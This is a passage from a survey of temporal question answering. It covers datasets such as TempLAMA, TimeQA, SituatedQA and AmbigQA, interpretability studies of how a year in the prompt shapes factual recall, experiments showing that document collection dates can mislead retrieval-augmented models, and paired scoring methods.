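To look for forgetting, Dhingra and colleagues tested each single-year model on the other years. F1 dropped quickly for both earlier and later years, and the drop was larger for later ones. This is an extreme case, because each model's extra training covered only one year.

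For later models, the newest years can be the ones with little coverage in the training text. In *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024) turned TempLAMA's sentences into questions and tested models from 2022 and 2023 on them. Performance rose for questions about later years until somewhere between 2015 and 2017 and then fell, although the models' training text continued until at least 2021. The researchers' explanation, the same as for LLaMA 2's outdated default year, is that the training text still contained too little about the newest facts.

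The Temporal model's lead over Uniform was larger for 2019–20, at 2.4 points, because it was better at giving answers that had stayed the same since training. Dhingra and colleagues report that no model predicted the facts that changed after training. One of their examples seems to contradict this, since the Temporal model gave the Brexit Party as Nigel Farage's party for 2019, the year he joined it. But T5's original training text included web pages from as late as April 2019, so the move may have been in that text.

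In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) took the idea of separate models further by training six small models from scratch, each on two years of web text from 2013 to 2024. To answer a question about a given year, they combined the models whose text wasn't from a later period. On 10,063 multiple-choice questions, some of them based on TimeQA, the combination did about 3% better than general models with 3 billion parameters that had the year in the prompt. But it averaged 49.6% on eight general tests, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the text, because splitting the text by date leaves each model with less to learn from about things that don't change.

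### Confidence about years after training

A model trained on past data can still learn which answers are likely to change in the future. To test this, Dhingra and colleagues took the queries that each model had answered correctly for 2018 and changed the year to each one from 2019 to 2029. All the models became less confident in the 2018 answer. The Temporal model's confidence fell faster, as it should, for facts that had changed at least once between 2010 and 2020 than for those that hadn't.

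They also wrote 86 queries of their own about the future and sorted them by how often one would expect the answer to change. The NBA All-Star Game moves to a new city almost every year, an athlete changes city every few years, and the Space Needle stays where it is. Every answer is either one of the 200 largest US cities or one of 249 countries, so the researchers could see how a model spread its probability over a fixed list. They measured the spread by entropy,

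*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …),

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible answers. A model that is certain of one city has an entropy of 0. If it thinks all 200 cities equally likely, and the logarithms are to base 2, its entropy is about 7.6.

The T5 model without news training had low, constant entropy for every kind of query and every year, so it was as confident about the All-Star Game as about the location of the Space Needle. The Uniform and Temporal models became less confident for later years and were least confident about the facts that change most often. The Temporal model's entropy for queries whose answers rarely or never change stayed nearly flat until 2022 and then began to rise, even though the Space Needle's location, for example, is no more likely to be different in 2029.

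This evidence is thin because there are only 86 queries, and the people who built the model wrote them. Dhingra and colleagues also point out that entropy mixes two kinds of uncertainty. A model may be unsure because the future is undecided or because it never learned the fact, and the test can't separate these.

The late rise may also have less to do with the future than with unfamiliar numbers. The Temporal model's training data contained no prefix like "year: 2025". *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (Tan, Ng and Bing, 2023) notes that T5 treats "2014" as a single unit but splits "2021" into "20" and "21". An unfamiliar year could make a model less confident in all its answers.

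### Adding new facts without losing old ones

Putting the year in front of the text helped when updating a model. Dhingra and colleagues trained the Uniform and Temporal models further on a mix of new text from 2019 and old text from 2010–18, and varied the share of new text. The Uniform model improved on 2019 and got worse on the earlier years at every share. The Temporal model lost very little on the earlier years as long as no more than 60% of the text was new.

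The Temporal model needed only 10,000 further steps on half new and half old text to match a model trained on all the years from the start, which took 300,000 steps. The label "year: 2019" probably helps because the model can store a new fact beside the old one instead of overwriting it. This saving is arguably a better reason to date the training text than the 1.5-point gain on TempLAMA.

### The most frequent answer as a shortcut

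TempLAMA has one query for each year, so an answer that held for eight years appears eight times. Tan and colleagues found that 70.69% of the queries have the most frequent answer for their subject. A model that always gave that answer, regardless of the year, could therefore get about 71% of the queries right.

Theresa May was Home Secretary for seven of the ten years from 2010 to 2019, so a model that always gives that answer is right for 70% of them. Always answering "Prime Minister" is right for only four of the ten. The Uniform model wrongly gave "Prime Minister" for 2014, presumably because the news mentions her in that role so often. Ignoring the year therefore works best when the answer a model tends to give is also the one that was correct for longest, which may not be the case for famous people.

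The T5 models all scored 30.5 or less, so their lack of knowledge hurt them far more than the shortcut helped. The 70.69% figure matters mainly for stronger models, because a model could score 60% or 70% on TempLAMA either by following the year or by learning a single fact about each subject very well.

Some models clearly ignored the year. Wallat, Jatowt and Anand counted how often a model gave the same answer for every year TempLAMA covers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from 2022, did this for 62.5% of the facts they tested, and the open model RedPajama 7B for 66.9%. RedPajama placed Cristiano Ronaldo at Real Madrid in every year, although he had moved to Juventus by 2019. Alpaca 7B repeated the same answer for only 21.4% of the facts, but many of its changing answers must have been wrong, because its exact match score was 3.8%, compared with 16.3% for text-davinci-003.

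Later open models are more sensitive to the date in a question, but not reliably. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 2,003 past facts. They compared the probability a model gave an answer when the question had the correct date and when it had a wrong one, for example "Barack Obama" as US president in 2011 and in 1998. The five best models gave the answer a higher probability with the correct date in 72% to 83% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

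The most consistent model, Gemma 2 27B, handled only 6% of the facts without a mistake. This result sounds worse than it is, because each fact came with about 11 correct dates and 74 incorrect ones, and a single mistake among all the comparisons was enough to fail.

Tan and colleagues also object to the short period that TempLAMA covers, because models have read more about 2010–2020 than about earlier decades. They asked models simple questions such as which year came three years before another. A T5 model trained on Natural Questions was right 47.5% of the time for years between 2000 and 2020, and at most 31.5% for any other 20-year period from 1900 to 2040. ChatGPT already got 99.6% of these questions right in 2023, but they don't test whether models remember facts from 1950 as well as those from 2015.

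Their own dataset, TempReason, makes the shortcut less useful. It includes only subjects with at least three dated facts for the same relation, and it has one dated question for each fact instead of one for each year. The test set averages 5.4 facts per subject, so a model that always gave the same answer for a subject would be right about one time in five.

TempReason has its own shortcut, however. Some of its questions ask what came before or after something else. When asked which position someone held before "Member of the 46th Parliament of the United Kingdom", a model can just change 46th to 45th. Without documents, a T5 model that Tan and colleagues trained for the task got 51.4% of such questions about positions exactly right, and 0.6% of those about other relations.

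TempReason also shows how far apart F1 and exact match can be. On questions with a date, a fine-tuned T5 model given no documents had an F1 of 23.2 but an exact match score of only 1.4%. When the prompt listed all the relevant facts with their dates, exact match rose to 82.6%. The model could usually pick the right fact from the list but could hardly ever recall it from memory. On TempLAMA itself, Wallat, Jatowt and Anand measured an F1 of 30.7 and an exact match score of 16.3% for text-davinci-003. Dhingra and colleagues report only F1 for the 2021 scores, so partial credit may make up a good deal of those too.

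### Tracing the year through a model

Another way to test whether a model uses the year is to alter its internal computations and see how this affects the answer. A language model stores a long list of numbers, called a state, for each token of the prompt and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's state. A second step then processes each state separately. The final state of the last token determines which word comes next.

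Attention works through many parallel channels, called heads. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, found one or two heads in each of three small models that seemed to matter mainly for dated facts. When they switched off two heads in Llama 2 7B, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 29.7% to 25.6% for dated facts, but only from 61.8% to 61.7% for facts that don't change. The heads evidently help recall what was true in a given year. But the model kept most of its ability without them, so other parts must contribute too.

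In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui looked for the whole path from the year in a prompt to the model's answer. They used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Ministral and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The prompts came from TempLAMA and always put the year first, as in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. Before each prompt came five completed sentences about other people, years and relations to show the format.

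The study included a subject only if its answer changes over the years and the model answered correctly for at least two years that have different answers. A model that names Real Madrid as Ronaldo's team for every year fails this condition, so giving the most frequent answer can't explain the results. Because of this selection, the study shows how these models use the year when they get such facts right, but not how often they get them right.

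#### Blocking attention

In one experiment, Niwa and colleagues stopped information about the year from reaching certain words and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time, from the bottom of the model to the top.

Blocking information about the year from reaching the subject's name did the most damage in the early and middle layers. Blocking it from reaching the last word of the prompt did little harm in the early layers, but more from the middle layers onwards. Blocking it from reaching the words in between, such as "played", made little difference. Information about the year seems to reach the answer by two routes, one through the subject's name and the other directly to the end of the prompt.

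#### The route through the name

The researchers ran the prompt for 2010 and the prompt for 2020 to see what information from the year reaches the model's internal state at the name. They copied the internal state of the last token of "Cristiano Ronaldo" from the 2010 run into the 2020 run. The rest of the second prompt still referred to 2020.

The copied state made the 2010 answer more likely and the 2020 answer less likely, and hardly affected answers for other years. So by the middle of the model, the state at Ronaldo's name favours the team he played for in the year mentioned and no longer represents the player in general.

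But the copied state might just carry a general signal for "2010" that would be the same for any name. To test this, Niwa and colleagues calculated the average change in the state between the same two years for other people and organisations, and added that change instead of copying the state. They also blocked the later words' access to the year so the model couldn't recover it elsewhere. Adding the average change had at most about a quarter of the effect of copying the state. In Llama, for instance, copying the state restored 37% of the difference between the two answers, while adding the average change restored 8%.

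The relation then determines how information moves from the name to the last word. The researchers found the heads whose attention to the name changed most when they replaced "played for" with another relation. When they removed what these heads, about 10% of the total, carried from the name to the last word, the model's top answer changed in 52% to 67% of the prompts. Doing the same to an equal number of comparable heads, chosen at random, changed it in 8% to 12%.

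#### The direct route

To test the direct route, Niwa and colleagues replaced the information passed from the year to the last word in the 2020 run with the corresponding information from the 2010 run. This shifted the model 37% to 49% of the way from the 2020 answer to the 2010 one.

They then repeated the experiment but froze the second step of every layer at the last word, so that it couldn't react to the change. The shift fell to 1% or less. The information that reaches the last word from "2010" therefore becomes a preference for Real Madrid only through later processing, mostly in the upper layers.

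#### How the two routes combine

In a final experiment, the researchers blocked all access to the year except through one route or both. Each route on its own strengthened the model's preference for the right answer. In three of the models, the sum of the two separate effects was within 5% of the effect of both routes together, and in the DeepSeek model it was 7% lower. Together, the routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's total influence, so some of it travels by routes the study didn't trace.

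Of the prompts where at least one route helped by itself, the other route also helped in 73% to 82%. With a stricter threshold for what counts as helping, this falls to 42% to 66%.

The balance depends on the kind of fact. The route through the name supplied 64% to 75% of the combined effect for positions such as Theresa May's, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams. All four models showed this difference, but Niwa and colleagues don't know what causes it.

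The results hold for English prompts that start with the year. These models read from left to right, so their representation of a name can include the year only if the year comes before the name. In "Which team did Cristiano Ronaldo play for in 2020?", the year comes too late for that. This could be why Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues found that models did slightly better with the year at the start of a question. Niwa and colleagues didn't test other positions for the year, because moving it while keeping the answer at the end gives sentences that either have a different structure or are rare in English.

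## How the date attached to a document can change the answer

TimeQA gives a model one article, and TempLAMA gives it none. A search system may instead supply several conflicting versions of a page, each with dates attached. The model has to work out which version fits the question, and a date unrelated to the facts can mislead it.

### Three kinds of date

The question date is the time the question is about. The revision date is when someone last edited the text. The collection date is when a program fetched the copy.

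Only the question date and the revision date help in choosing between versions of a document. If a question is about 16 July 2025, the best source is usually the last version edited on or before that day. The date of retrieval doesn't help, because fetching a 2024 version in July 2025 doesn't update its text. Even the revision date is only a guide, since an editor may correct a spelling mistake and leave an outdated fact in place. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) points out that publication dates have the same weakness, because a new page can describe a policy that has already expired.

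Web-collection tools such as Diffbot and Firecrawl record the date they collected a page and can pass it on. A copy collected later may still be an older version of the page. For example, a system might save a page one day and fetch an older copy of it from another site the next.

### Swapping only the collection dates

In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues tested whether collection dates affect a model's answers. One of their questions asks which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris plays for, as of 16 July 2025. The prompt contains extracts from two versions of Harris's Wikipedia page:

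| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Revision date | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Collection date, first prompt | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection date, second prompt | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

The two prompts differ only in which version has the question date as its collection date. The correct answer is Boston in both. The newer version lists Columbus among Harris's former teams, and the instructions explain what each date means.

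TimeQA's consistency test also changed a single date, the one the question asked about. In SituatedQA's comparison of stable and updated facts, the documents changed along with their date. Here the question and documents stay the same, so any consistent change in the answers must come from the collection dates.

The questions come from a dataset introduced in *DynaQuest* (Lin, Li and Ng, 2025). *DynaQuest* compares the fact boxes in dated versions of Wikipedia pages and turns the differences into questions. For example, the prime minister listed on the page about France changed from Gabriel Attal to Michel Barnier between 1 and 15 September 2024. The reference answers follow the page, so some may reflect a corrected mistake rather than a new event. This matters little for the swap, because both prompts have the same reference answer.

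### Answers shift to the older fact

Oh and colleagues tested five open models on 595 Wikipedia pages, presenting the older and newer versions in both orders. When the older version was labelled with the question date as its collection date, exact match fell by 37.6 to 51.4 points. Qwen2.5-72B dropped from 77.1% to 28.3%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 from 51.0% to 3.7%. Matches with the older answer rose by 37.6 to 49.8 points, so most of the lost answers had shifted to the older fact.

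The researchers repeated the test on 128 other pages and also ran it without collection dates. These are the exact match scores in per cent, with the losses in points:

| Model | Newer version has the question date | No collection dates | Older version has the question date | Loss from the swap | Loss on the 595 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 61.3 | 26.2 | 38.3 | 40.1 |
| Phi-4 | 50.0 | 46.9 | 7.0 | 43.0 | 47.3 |
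| Mistral Small 24B | 64.1 | 60.9 | 16.4 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 67.6 | 68.4 | 27.0 | 40.6 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.4 | 71.5 | 20.3 | 53.1 | 48.8 |

A helpful collection date raised the scores by at most about three points compared with having no collection dates, while a misleading one lowered them by 35 to 51 points. The models often found the newer answer from the text and the revision dates, but a misleading collection date could override this.

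Missing evidence doesn't explain the losses. They were even larger, at 44.6 to 59.4 points, on the 411 of 595 pages whose extracts contained both the older and the newer answer.

### What the controls rule out

Oh and colleagues varied the test to rule out other explanations. The losses are for the same five models:

| Change to the test | Loss in points | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| Question day and the day before, instead of the day after | 29.0 to 39.6 | Models prefer the copy collected first |
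| Instruction not to choose by collection date | 37.9 to 50.8 | Models think they should use this date |
| Note that both texts are archived versions | 42.2 to 57.8 | Models take the older text for the live page |
| Invented facts | 92.2 to 95.7 | Models remember the older answer |
| Question date with the month in words | 31.6 to 53.1 | Models look for an identical string of characters |

In the original test, the copy with the question date was collected first. When the test used the day before instead of the day after, that copy was collected last. On the 497 pages where this change was possible, the loss for Qwen2.5-72B shrank from 49.6 to 32.2 points, and Phi-4 and Mistral also improved. The order of collection therefore matters for some models, but it can't explain the whole effect.

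A more serious objection is that someone who sees a page collected on 16 July may reasonably assume that the live site named Columbus on that day. To address this, the note explained that both texts were archived versions and that fetching an old version later doesn't update it. The note didn't clearly reduce the loss in any model, and Mistral's loss grew by 10.2 points.

For the invented facts, the researchers wrote 128 pairs of short records, for example about a fictional company that moves its headquarters. Without collection dates, the models gave the newer answer 96.9% to 100% of the time. When the older record had the question date, the models gave the newer answer at most 7.4% of the time. Because the facts were invented, the models couldn't have remembered the older answers from training. The losses may be larger than on Wikipedia because the models started close to 100% and because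 the records had no clues like Harris's list of former teams.

Changing the question date from a form like "2025-01-16" to "January 16, 2025" clearly helped only Phi-4, whose loss shrank by 11.3 points. The models therefore don't need the same characters to appear twice.

How close the collection dates are to the question date matters much more. In one test, both collection dates came after the question date, one by a day and the other by a week. Giving the older version the closer date lowered four models' scores by 28.2 to 38.9 points but had no clear effect on Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers moved both dates to months after the question, still a week apart, swapping them changed the scores by at most 6.2 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

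The label on the date seems to matter less. In another comparison, the researchers gave both versions the question date instead of dates from their own periods. Exact match fell by 5.5 to 25.4 points when the label described a collection date, and by 7.6 to 25.4 points when it described an administrative date unrelated to how current the text was.

These results suggest that the models tend to favor text with a date near the one in the question, whatever that date means. The search system that chose a passage about the wrong baseball record because it mentioned 1988 made a similar mistake. But the result for Qwen2.5-7B shows that the models don't always choose the nearest date.

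### Reasoning and newer models

The main test ran Qwen3.5-35B with its optional reasoning mode turned off. Oh and colleagues also compared the model with and without reasoning on the 128 pages, using the same sampling settings and two runs of each. Reasoning reduced the loss from 30.1 points to 11.1. It also raised exact match from 59.6% to 72.1% when the newer version had the question date, so the model became better at the task in general.

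Reasoning doesn't always help this much. Two other reasoning models, Ministral 3 14B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, lost 13.1 and 51.8 points.

The swap had little effect on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are close to the leading models of late 2026. The researchers ran both at high and low reasoning effort. Each pair of exact match scores below gives the result when the newer version had the question date, followed by the result when the older one did. The changes come from unrounded scores:

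| Model and effort | Wikipedia pages | Change | Invented facts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 67.6%, 66.4% | −1.2 | 100%, 100% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 66.4%, 65.6% | −0.8 | 100%, 99.6% | −0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high | 74.6%, 74.2% | −0.4 | 100%, 100% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low | 71.5%, 69.1% | −2.3 | 100%, 85.9% | −14.1 |

The drop of 14.1 points comes mostly from how the answers were worded. At low effort and with the misleading dates, Claude Fable 5.1 gave 256 answers to the invented questions, and 220 matched the newer answer exactly. Another 14 gave the newer answer with extra text, 21 mentioned both answers, and only one gave the older answer alone. A reply with both answers may still confuse a user, but that is a different fault from choosing the older answer.

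Differences in wording also lower the Wikipedia scores. GPT-6 Astra's replies contained the newer answer but not the older one for about 82% of the questions, well above its exact match scores.

The two models weren't simply recalling the answers. At high effort and without the documents, GPT-6 Astra matched the reference for 21.9% of the Wikipedia questions and Claude Fable 5.1 for 7.8%. On the pages where these closed-book answers were wrong, the swap still lowered their scores by only 2.0 and 0.4 points, respectively.

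None of the four changes on Wikipedia pages is distinguishable from zero, but the sample is too small to rule out a true loss of about five points. The results also don't show why these models do better. Neither model can run with reasoning turned off, so the effect of reasoning can't be separated from that of size or training. A recent release date isn't enough to explain the difference, since Qwen3.5 came out in 2026 and still lost 37.6 points on the 595 pages when run without reasoning.

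### When models ignore a date that matters

Models can also respond too little to a date that should change their answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) reversed the collection-date test by keeping an old document fixed and changing the date for which the model had to answer. The documents supported claims that were once correct, such as medical advice that experts later withdrew.

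In 50 such cases, the right answer changed between the two dates. When the prompt contained only dates, Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer correctly in six cases and Llama 3.1 70B in seven. When the prompt also stated when the old document stopped applying, Qwen changed its answer in all 50 and Llama in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

The low scores with dates alone are partly due to missing information. A reader can't tell from an old document when its advice will stop applying, so the model needed to have learned about the later change in training. The high scores show that these models could compare dates when the prompt specified which comparison mattered.

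Ahmed and colleagues also found that a single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 got right without documents. This probably overstates the problem, because the study's standard prompt called the document "most current" and instructed models to follow it over their training. In a test without that label or instruction, outdated documents overturned 37% of a Qwen2.5 model's correct answers and 30% of a Llama 3.1 model's.

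Where a date appears matters too. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested models on Vietnamese addresses after a July 2025 reform merged many provinces. It included only models that knew about the reform and gave them no documents. With reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for at least 68% of the questions. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, 7 of 8 never gave only the old province. The test used only 80 addresses and one run per model, and it doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the date's position.

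### Publication dates and conflicting versions

Earlier work had shown that an attached date can affect which documents a model prefers. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven older models rank 100 passages by relevance. They then added invented publication dates, with the oldest on the top passage and the newest on the bottom one, and had the models rank the passages again. The average date of the top ten passages moved 0.8 to 4.8 years later. This shift is modest, since reversing the list would have moved the average by 90 years. Preferring recent text can be sensible, but not when only the date has changed.

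Conflicting facts can cause errors even without misleading dates. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (Özer and Yıldız, 2025) built questions from TempLAMA, such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014, and paired them with old versions of Wikipedia pages. On the questions that Llama 3.1 70B had answered correctly without documents, it got 83% right when given the page version closest to the date asked about, and 76% when given the latest version.

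A later page often mentions more teams, which gives the model more chances to choose the wrong one. An editor may also have removed the old fact by then. Some loss is likely even without these changes, because the first round probably included lucky guesses that the model wouldn't repeat. The documents were still useful overall, since the model also answered 65% and 62% of the questions it had previously got wrong.

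### How often this might happen

Oh and colleagues chose the collection dates themselves, so their results don't show how often real systems make these mistakes. The effect is large only when an outdated version has a collection date close to the question date. This seems most likely for questions about the present, when a system may fetch an old copy on the day the user asks. For a question about 2019, all the copies may have much later collection dates, and swapping distant dates had little effect.

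The researchers ran one test with the real collection date, 11 October 2026, when they had fetched both versions of the 128 pages. This was about six months to two years after the dates in the questions. Showing this date lowered exact match by 3.5 to 15.2 points compared with leaving it out, and the drop was statistically significant in three of the five models. Much of the drop may come from the extra field itself, since writing "unknown" instead of a date also lowered scores by 1.2 to 8.6 points.

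Outsiders can't easily measure the problem in commercial search services. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tried to detect answers based on old copies of public pages, but only Anthropic's replies included the time of each fetch. For the other services, the study couldn't confidently tell an outdated answer from an ordinary mistake.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by choosing which version the model sees. When a program supplied only the latest version dated no later than the question date, exact match on questions about the earlier date rose by 15.0 to 30.9 points compared with supplying both versions without collection dates. But the program must be able to identify the texts as versions of the same page, and it may discard a later version that corrects a mistake in the earlier one.

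## The four datasets compared

The datasets differ most in whether they provide the context. AmbigQA leaves it out, so the system has to work out what it could be, while the other three provide it in the question or alongside it.

| | AmbigQA | SituatedQA | TimeQA | TempLAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Missing | Supplied: a date or a place | Stated in the question | Supplied: a year |
| Source of questions | Google searches (NQ-Open) | Mostly Google searches, some with the place removed | Templates filled from Wikidata, some reworded by people | Nine sentences filled from Wikidata |
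| Annotators | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers, who checked Wikidata against articles | None; answers come straight from Wikidata |
| Documents | Wikipedia, by search | Wikipedia, by search, or none | One Wikipedia article | None |
| Expected output | Every answer, each with a disambiguated question | One answer | One answer, or none if the article lacks it | The missing words |
| Scoring | F1 over whole answers | Exact match | Exact match and word-level F1 | Word-level F1 |
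| Period | For questions that depend on the date, up to three events before 2018 | The current and previous answer as of February 2021 | No fixed period; one example is from the 1770s | 2010 to 2020 |

AmbigQA and SituatedQA start from real searches, so they can show what people leave out of their questions. TimeQA and TempLAMA can't show this because their questions are generated, but they cover thousands of facts with known start and end dates. Zhang and Choi criticise such generated questions as limited in scope and diversity.

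### One footballer in four datasets

The footballer Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2012 and for Juventus in 2019. The table shows how each dataset could test these facts. The TempLAMA row is an example from the paper that introduced the dataset, and the other rows are invented.

| Dataset | What the system receives | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | "Which club does Cristiano Ronaldo play for?" | Real Madrid, perhaps with his earlier clubs, Manchester United and Sporting CP |
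| SituatedQA | The same question with "as of 2012" or "as of 2019" | Real Madrid for 2012, Juventus for 2019 |
| TimeQA | His Wikipedia article and "Which team did Cristiano Ronaldo play for in 2012?" or "… in 2019?" | Real Madrid for 2012, Juventus for 2019 |
| TempLAMA | "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" with the year 2012 or 2019 | Real Madrid for 2012, Juventus FC for 2019 |

"Juventus" would get no credit in AmbigQA because Ronaldo moved there in July 2018, after the cut-off for date-dependent questions. A SituatedQA timeline from February 2021 would include Real Madrid and Juventus but not Manchester United, so it couldn't be used to test 2008. In TimeQA, the questions about 2012 and 2019 would both belong to the hard version, since those years fall within his time at each club. The easy version would ask about "from 2009 to 2018".

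Ronaldo also played for Portugal in both years. If the reference answers for "plays for" included national teams, a model could answer "Portugal" each time and be right without using the year.

### Is a question ambiguous if it only lacks a date?

Min and colleagues count dependence on a date as one of six types of ambiguity and found it in 13% of their sample. Zhang and Choi reply that people normally assume a question is about the present time and their own location. Under that assumption, a question about the prime minister has one answer, and people often don't consider it ambiguous. They therefore want researchers to model missing context separately from ambiguity in the question's meaning.

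Adding a date or place to a question doesn't remove its other ambiguities. "Which club did Ronaldo play for in 2004?" has a date but still has two answers, because Cristiano Ronaldo was at Manchester United and the Brazilian striker Ronaldo was at Real Madrid.

The argument is stronger for dates than for places. A system that knows the date can usually answer for today without asking, because the user shares that date. Assuming that a question is about the user's location doesn't help the system answer it unless the user's device sends that location.

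Zhang and Choi also argue that 13% is too low as an estimate of how many questions depend on a date. The gap is probably larger than it looks, because Min and colleagues probably sampled only questions with several answers. The 13% would then apply to about half of the development data, or roughly 7% of all questions. The six types in their sample add up to 121%, or 121 labels for 100 items. If about half of those items had a single answer, and so no label, the others would have needed about 2.4 labels each, which is less likely.

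Zhang and Choi estimate that 16.5% of NQ-Open questions have answers that depend on date or place. In a later check of AmbigNQ, Lee, Park and colleagues set aside 321 of 2,000 questions (16%) because their answers change over time.

The annotators' instructions may explain much of the difference. If the question is who holds a sports record, an annotator asked whether the answer changes over time will say yes, but one asked to find every plausible answer may give only the current holder, and the question then counts as unambiguous.

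TimeQA and TempLAMA avoid the dispute by specifying the time. They can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because they include only facts that change. Chen and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of Natural Questions contain a time specifier. If about 16% of searches have answers that depend on the date, people leave the date out far more often than they state it.

None of these figures shows how often people leave out a necessary place, because the original annotators often rejected such questions.

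Surveys have adopted the separation between ambiguous and time-sensitive questions without defining it clearly. Srivastava and Memon (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, reviewed 52 question-answering datasets and put AmbigNQ under "ambiguous" but SituatedQA and TimeQA under "time-sensitive". They define ambiguous questions as ones that lack enough context for a single answer, which would also cover a SituatedQA question without its date. Their definition of time-sensitive questions mentions when someone asks, but one of their examples is about who won an Oscar in 2016, which has the same answer whenever someone asks. They also describe all 14,042 AmbigNQ questions as ambiguous, though only about half are.

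### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

A system can give a wrong answer for at least five reasons, and each dataset helps to identify only some of them:

| Cause | AmbigQA | SituatedQA | TimeQA | TempLAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the fact | Ask each disambiguated question | Hard to separate from ignored context | The article supplies the fact | Hard to separate from ignored context |
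| The search missed the document | Look for the answers in the retrieved passages | Look for the answer in the retrieved passages | Compare a supplied article with a search | Doesn't arise |
| The model ignored the context | The question has no stated context | Check whether the answer fits another date or place | Change the date in the question | Compare the answers for different years |
| The model reasoned wrongly about dates | Can't be isolated | Compare Start and Sampled dates | Compare the easy and hard versions | Plays little part |
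| Scoring rejected a correct wording | Needs a human check | Needs a human check | Needs a human check | Needs a human check |

Of the four datasets, TimeQA shows most clearly how much accuracy is lost when search misses the right document. When Chen and colleagues gave the BigBird model the right article, it correctly answered 45.5% of the easy questions that people had reworded. When it had to search Wikipedia, it answered 13.9%. The top search result was correct for 28.8% of easy questions. If BigBird read the articles it found as well as those it was given, it would answer about 13% (0.288 × 45.5), so missed documents explain nearly all of the loss. The same calculation for the hard questions gives 9.8%, close to the actual 10.4%.

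It is harder to tell whether a model never learned a fact or didn't use the context in the question. If a model answers "Real Madrid" when asked for Ronaldo's team in 2019, it may not have used the year, or it may never have learned about his move to Juventus. Reversing the question, as Wallat and colleagues did with other facts, can help distinguish the two. If the model correctly dates Ronaldo's time at Juventus but still answers "Real Madrid" for 2019, it has learned the fact but isn't using it.

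Another way is to supply the facts. Tan and colleagues divide the task into finding the possible answers, dating each one, and choosing the one that fits the question. They test models with no documents, with a Wikipedia article, and with a shuffled list of all the relevant facts with their dates. Given the list, a model doesn't have to remember or find the facts, so the remaining errors must come from how it uses the dates or from the wording of its answers.

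Differences in wording between a model's answer and the reference answer can lower scores on all four datasets. Studies can reduce this problem by accepting other names for the same answer, as *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* did with TempLAMA.

### Scoring answers in pairs

The scores above are averages over single questions, which can hide a model that ignores the context. Paired scoring gives credit only if the model is right in two contexts that have different answers:

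pair score = 1[answer for *c*₁ is *a*₁] × 1[answer for *c*₂ is *a*₂]

Each bracket is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. A model that ignores the context gives the same answer both times, so at least one bracket is always 0. For Ronaldo's clubs, the scores would be:

| Model | Answer for 2012 | Answer for 2019 | Single questions | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the year | Real Madrid | Juventus | 2 of 2 | 1 |
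| Always gives the older club | Real Madrid | Real Madrid | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Always gives the newer club | Juventus | Juventus | 1 of 2 | 0 |

The difference is larger if the questions cover every year from 2010 to 2020, as in TempLAMA. Ronaldo was at Real Madrid for all or part of nine of those 11 years, so a model that always named that club would answer 82% of the questions correctly. If we leave out 2018, when he played for both clubs, we can pair a Real Madrid year with a Juventus year in 16 ways, and the model would get none of those pairs right.

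*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) applied this idea to groups of similar inputs that may have different correct answers. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for every input in the group. *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same rule to count failures on questions about the order of events. A group of slightly altered questions counts as inconsistent if any answer is wrong.

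A pair score also depends on how many single questions the model gets right. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) therefore compares the share of groups a model gets fully right with the range possible at its accuracy. For example, a model that answers 60% of the questions in a set of pairs correctly must get both questions right in at least 20% of the pairs and can do so in at most 60%. If its errors fell at random, it would get about 36% of the pairs right. A result near 20% would suggest that it often gives the same answer in both contexts.

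Scores also depend on group size. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly, with independent errors, gets every answer right in 81% of pairs but only 35% of groups of ten. Ammar Khodja and colleagues object that TimeQA and TempReason test each fact only once. Their own test allows no mistakes across dozens of dates, so its percentages can't be compared with scores on pairs.

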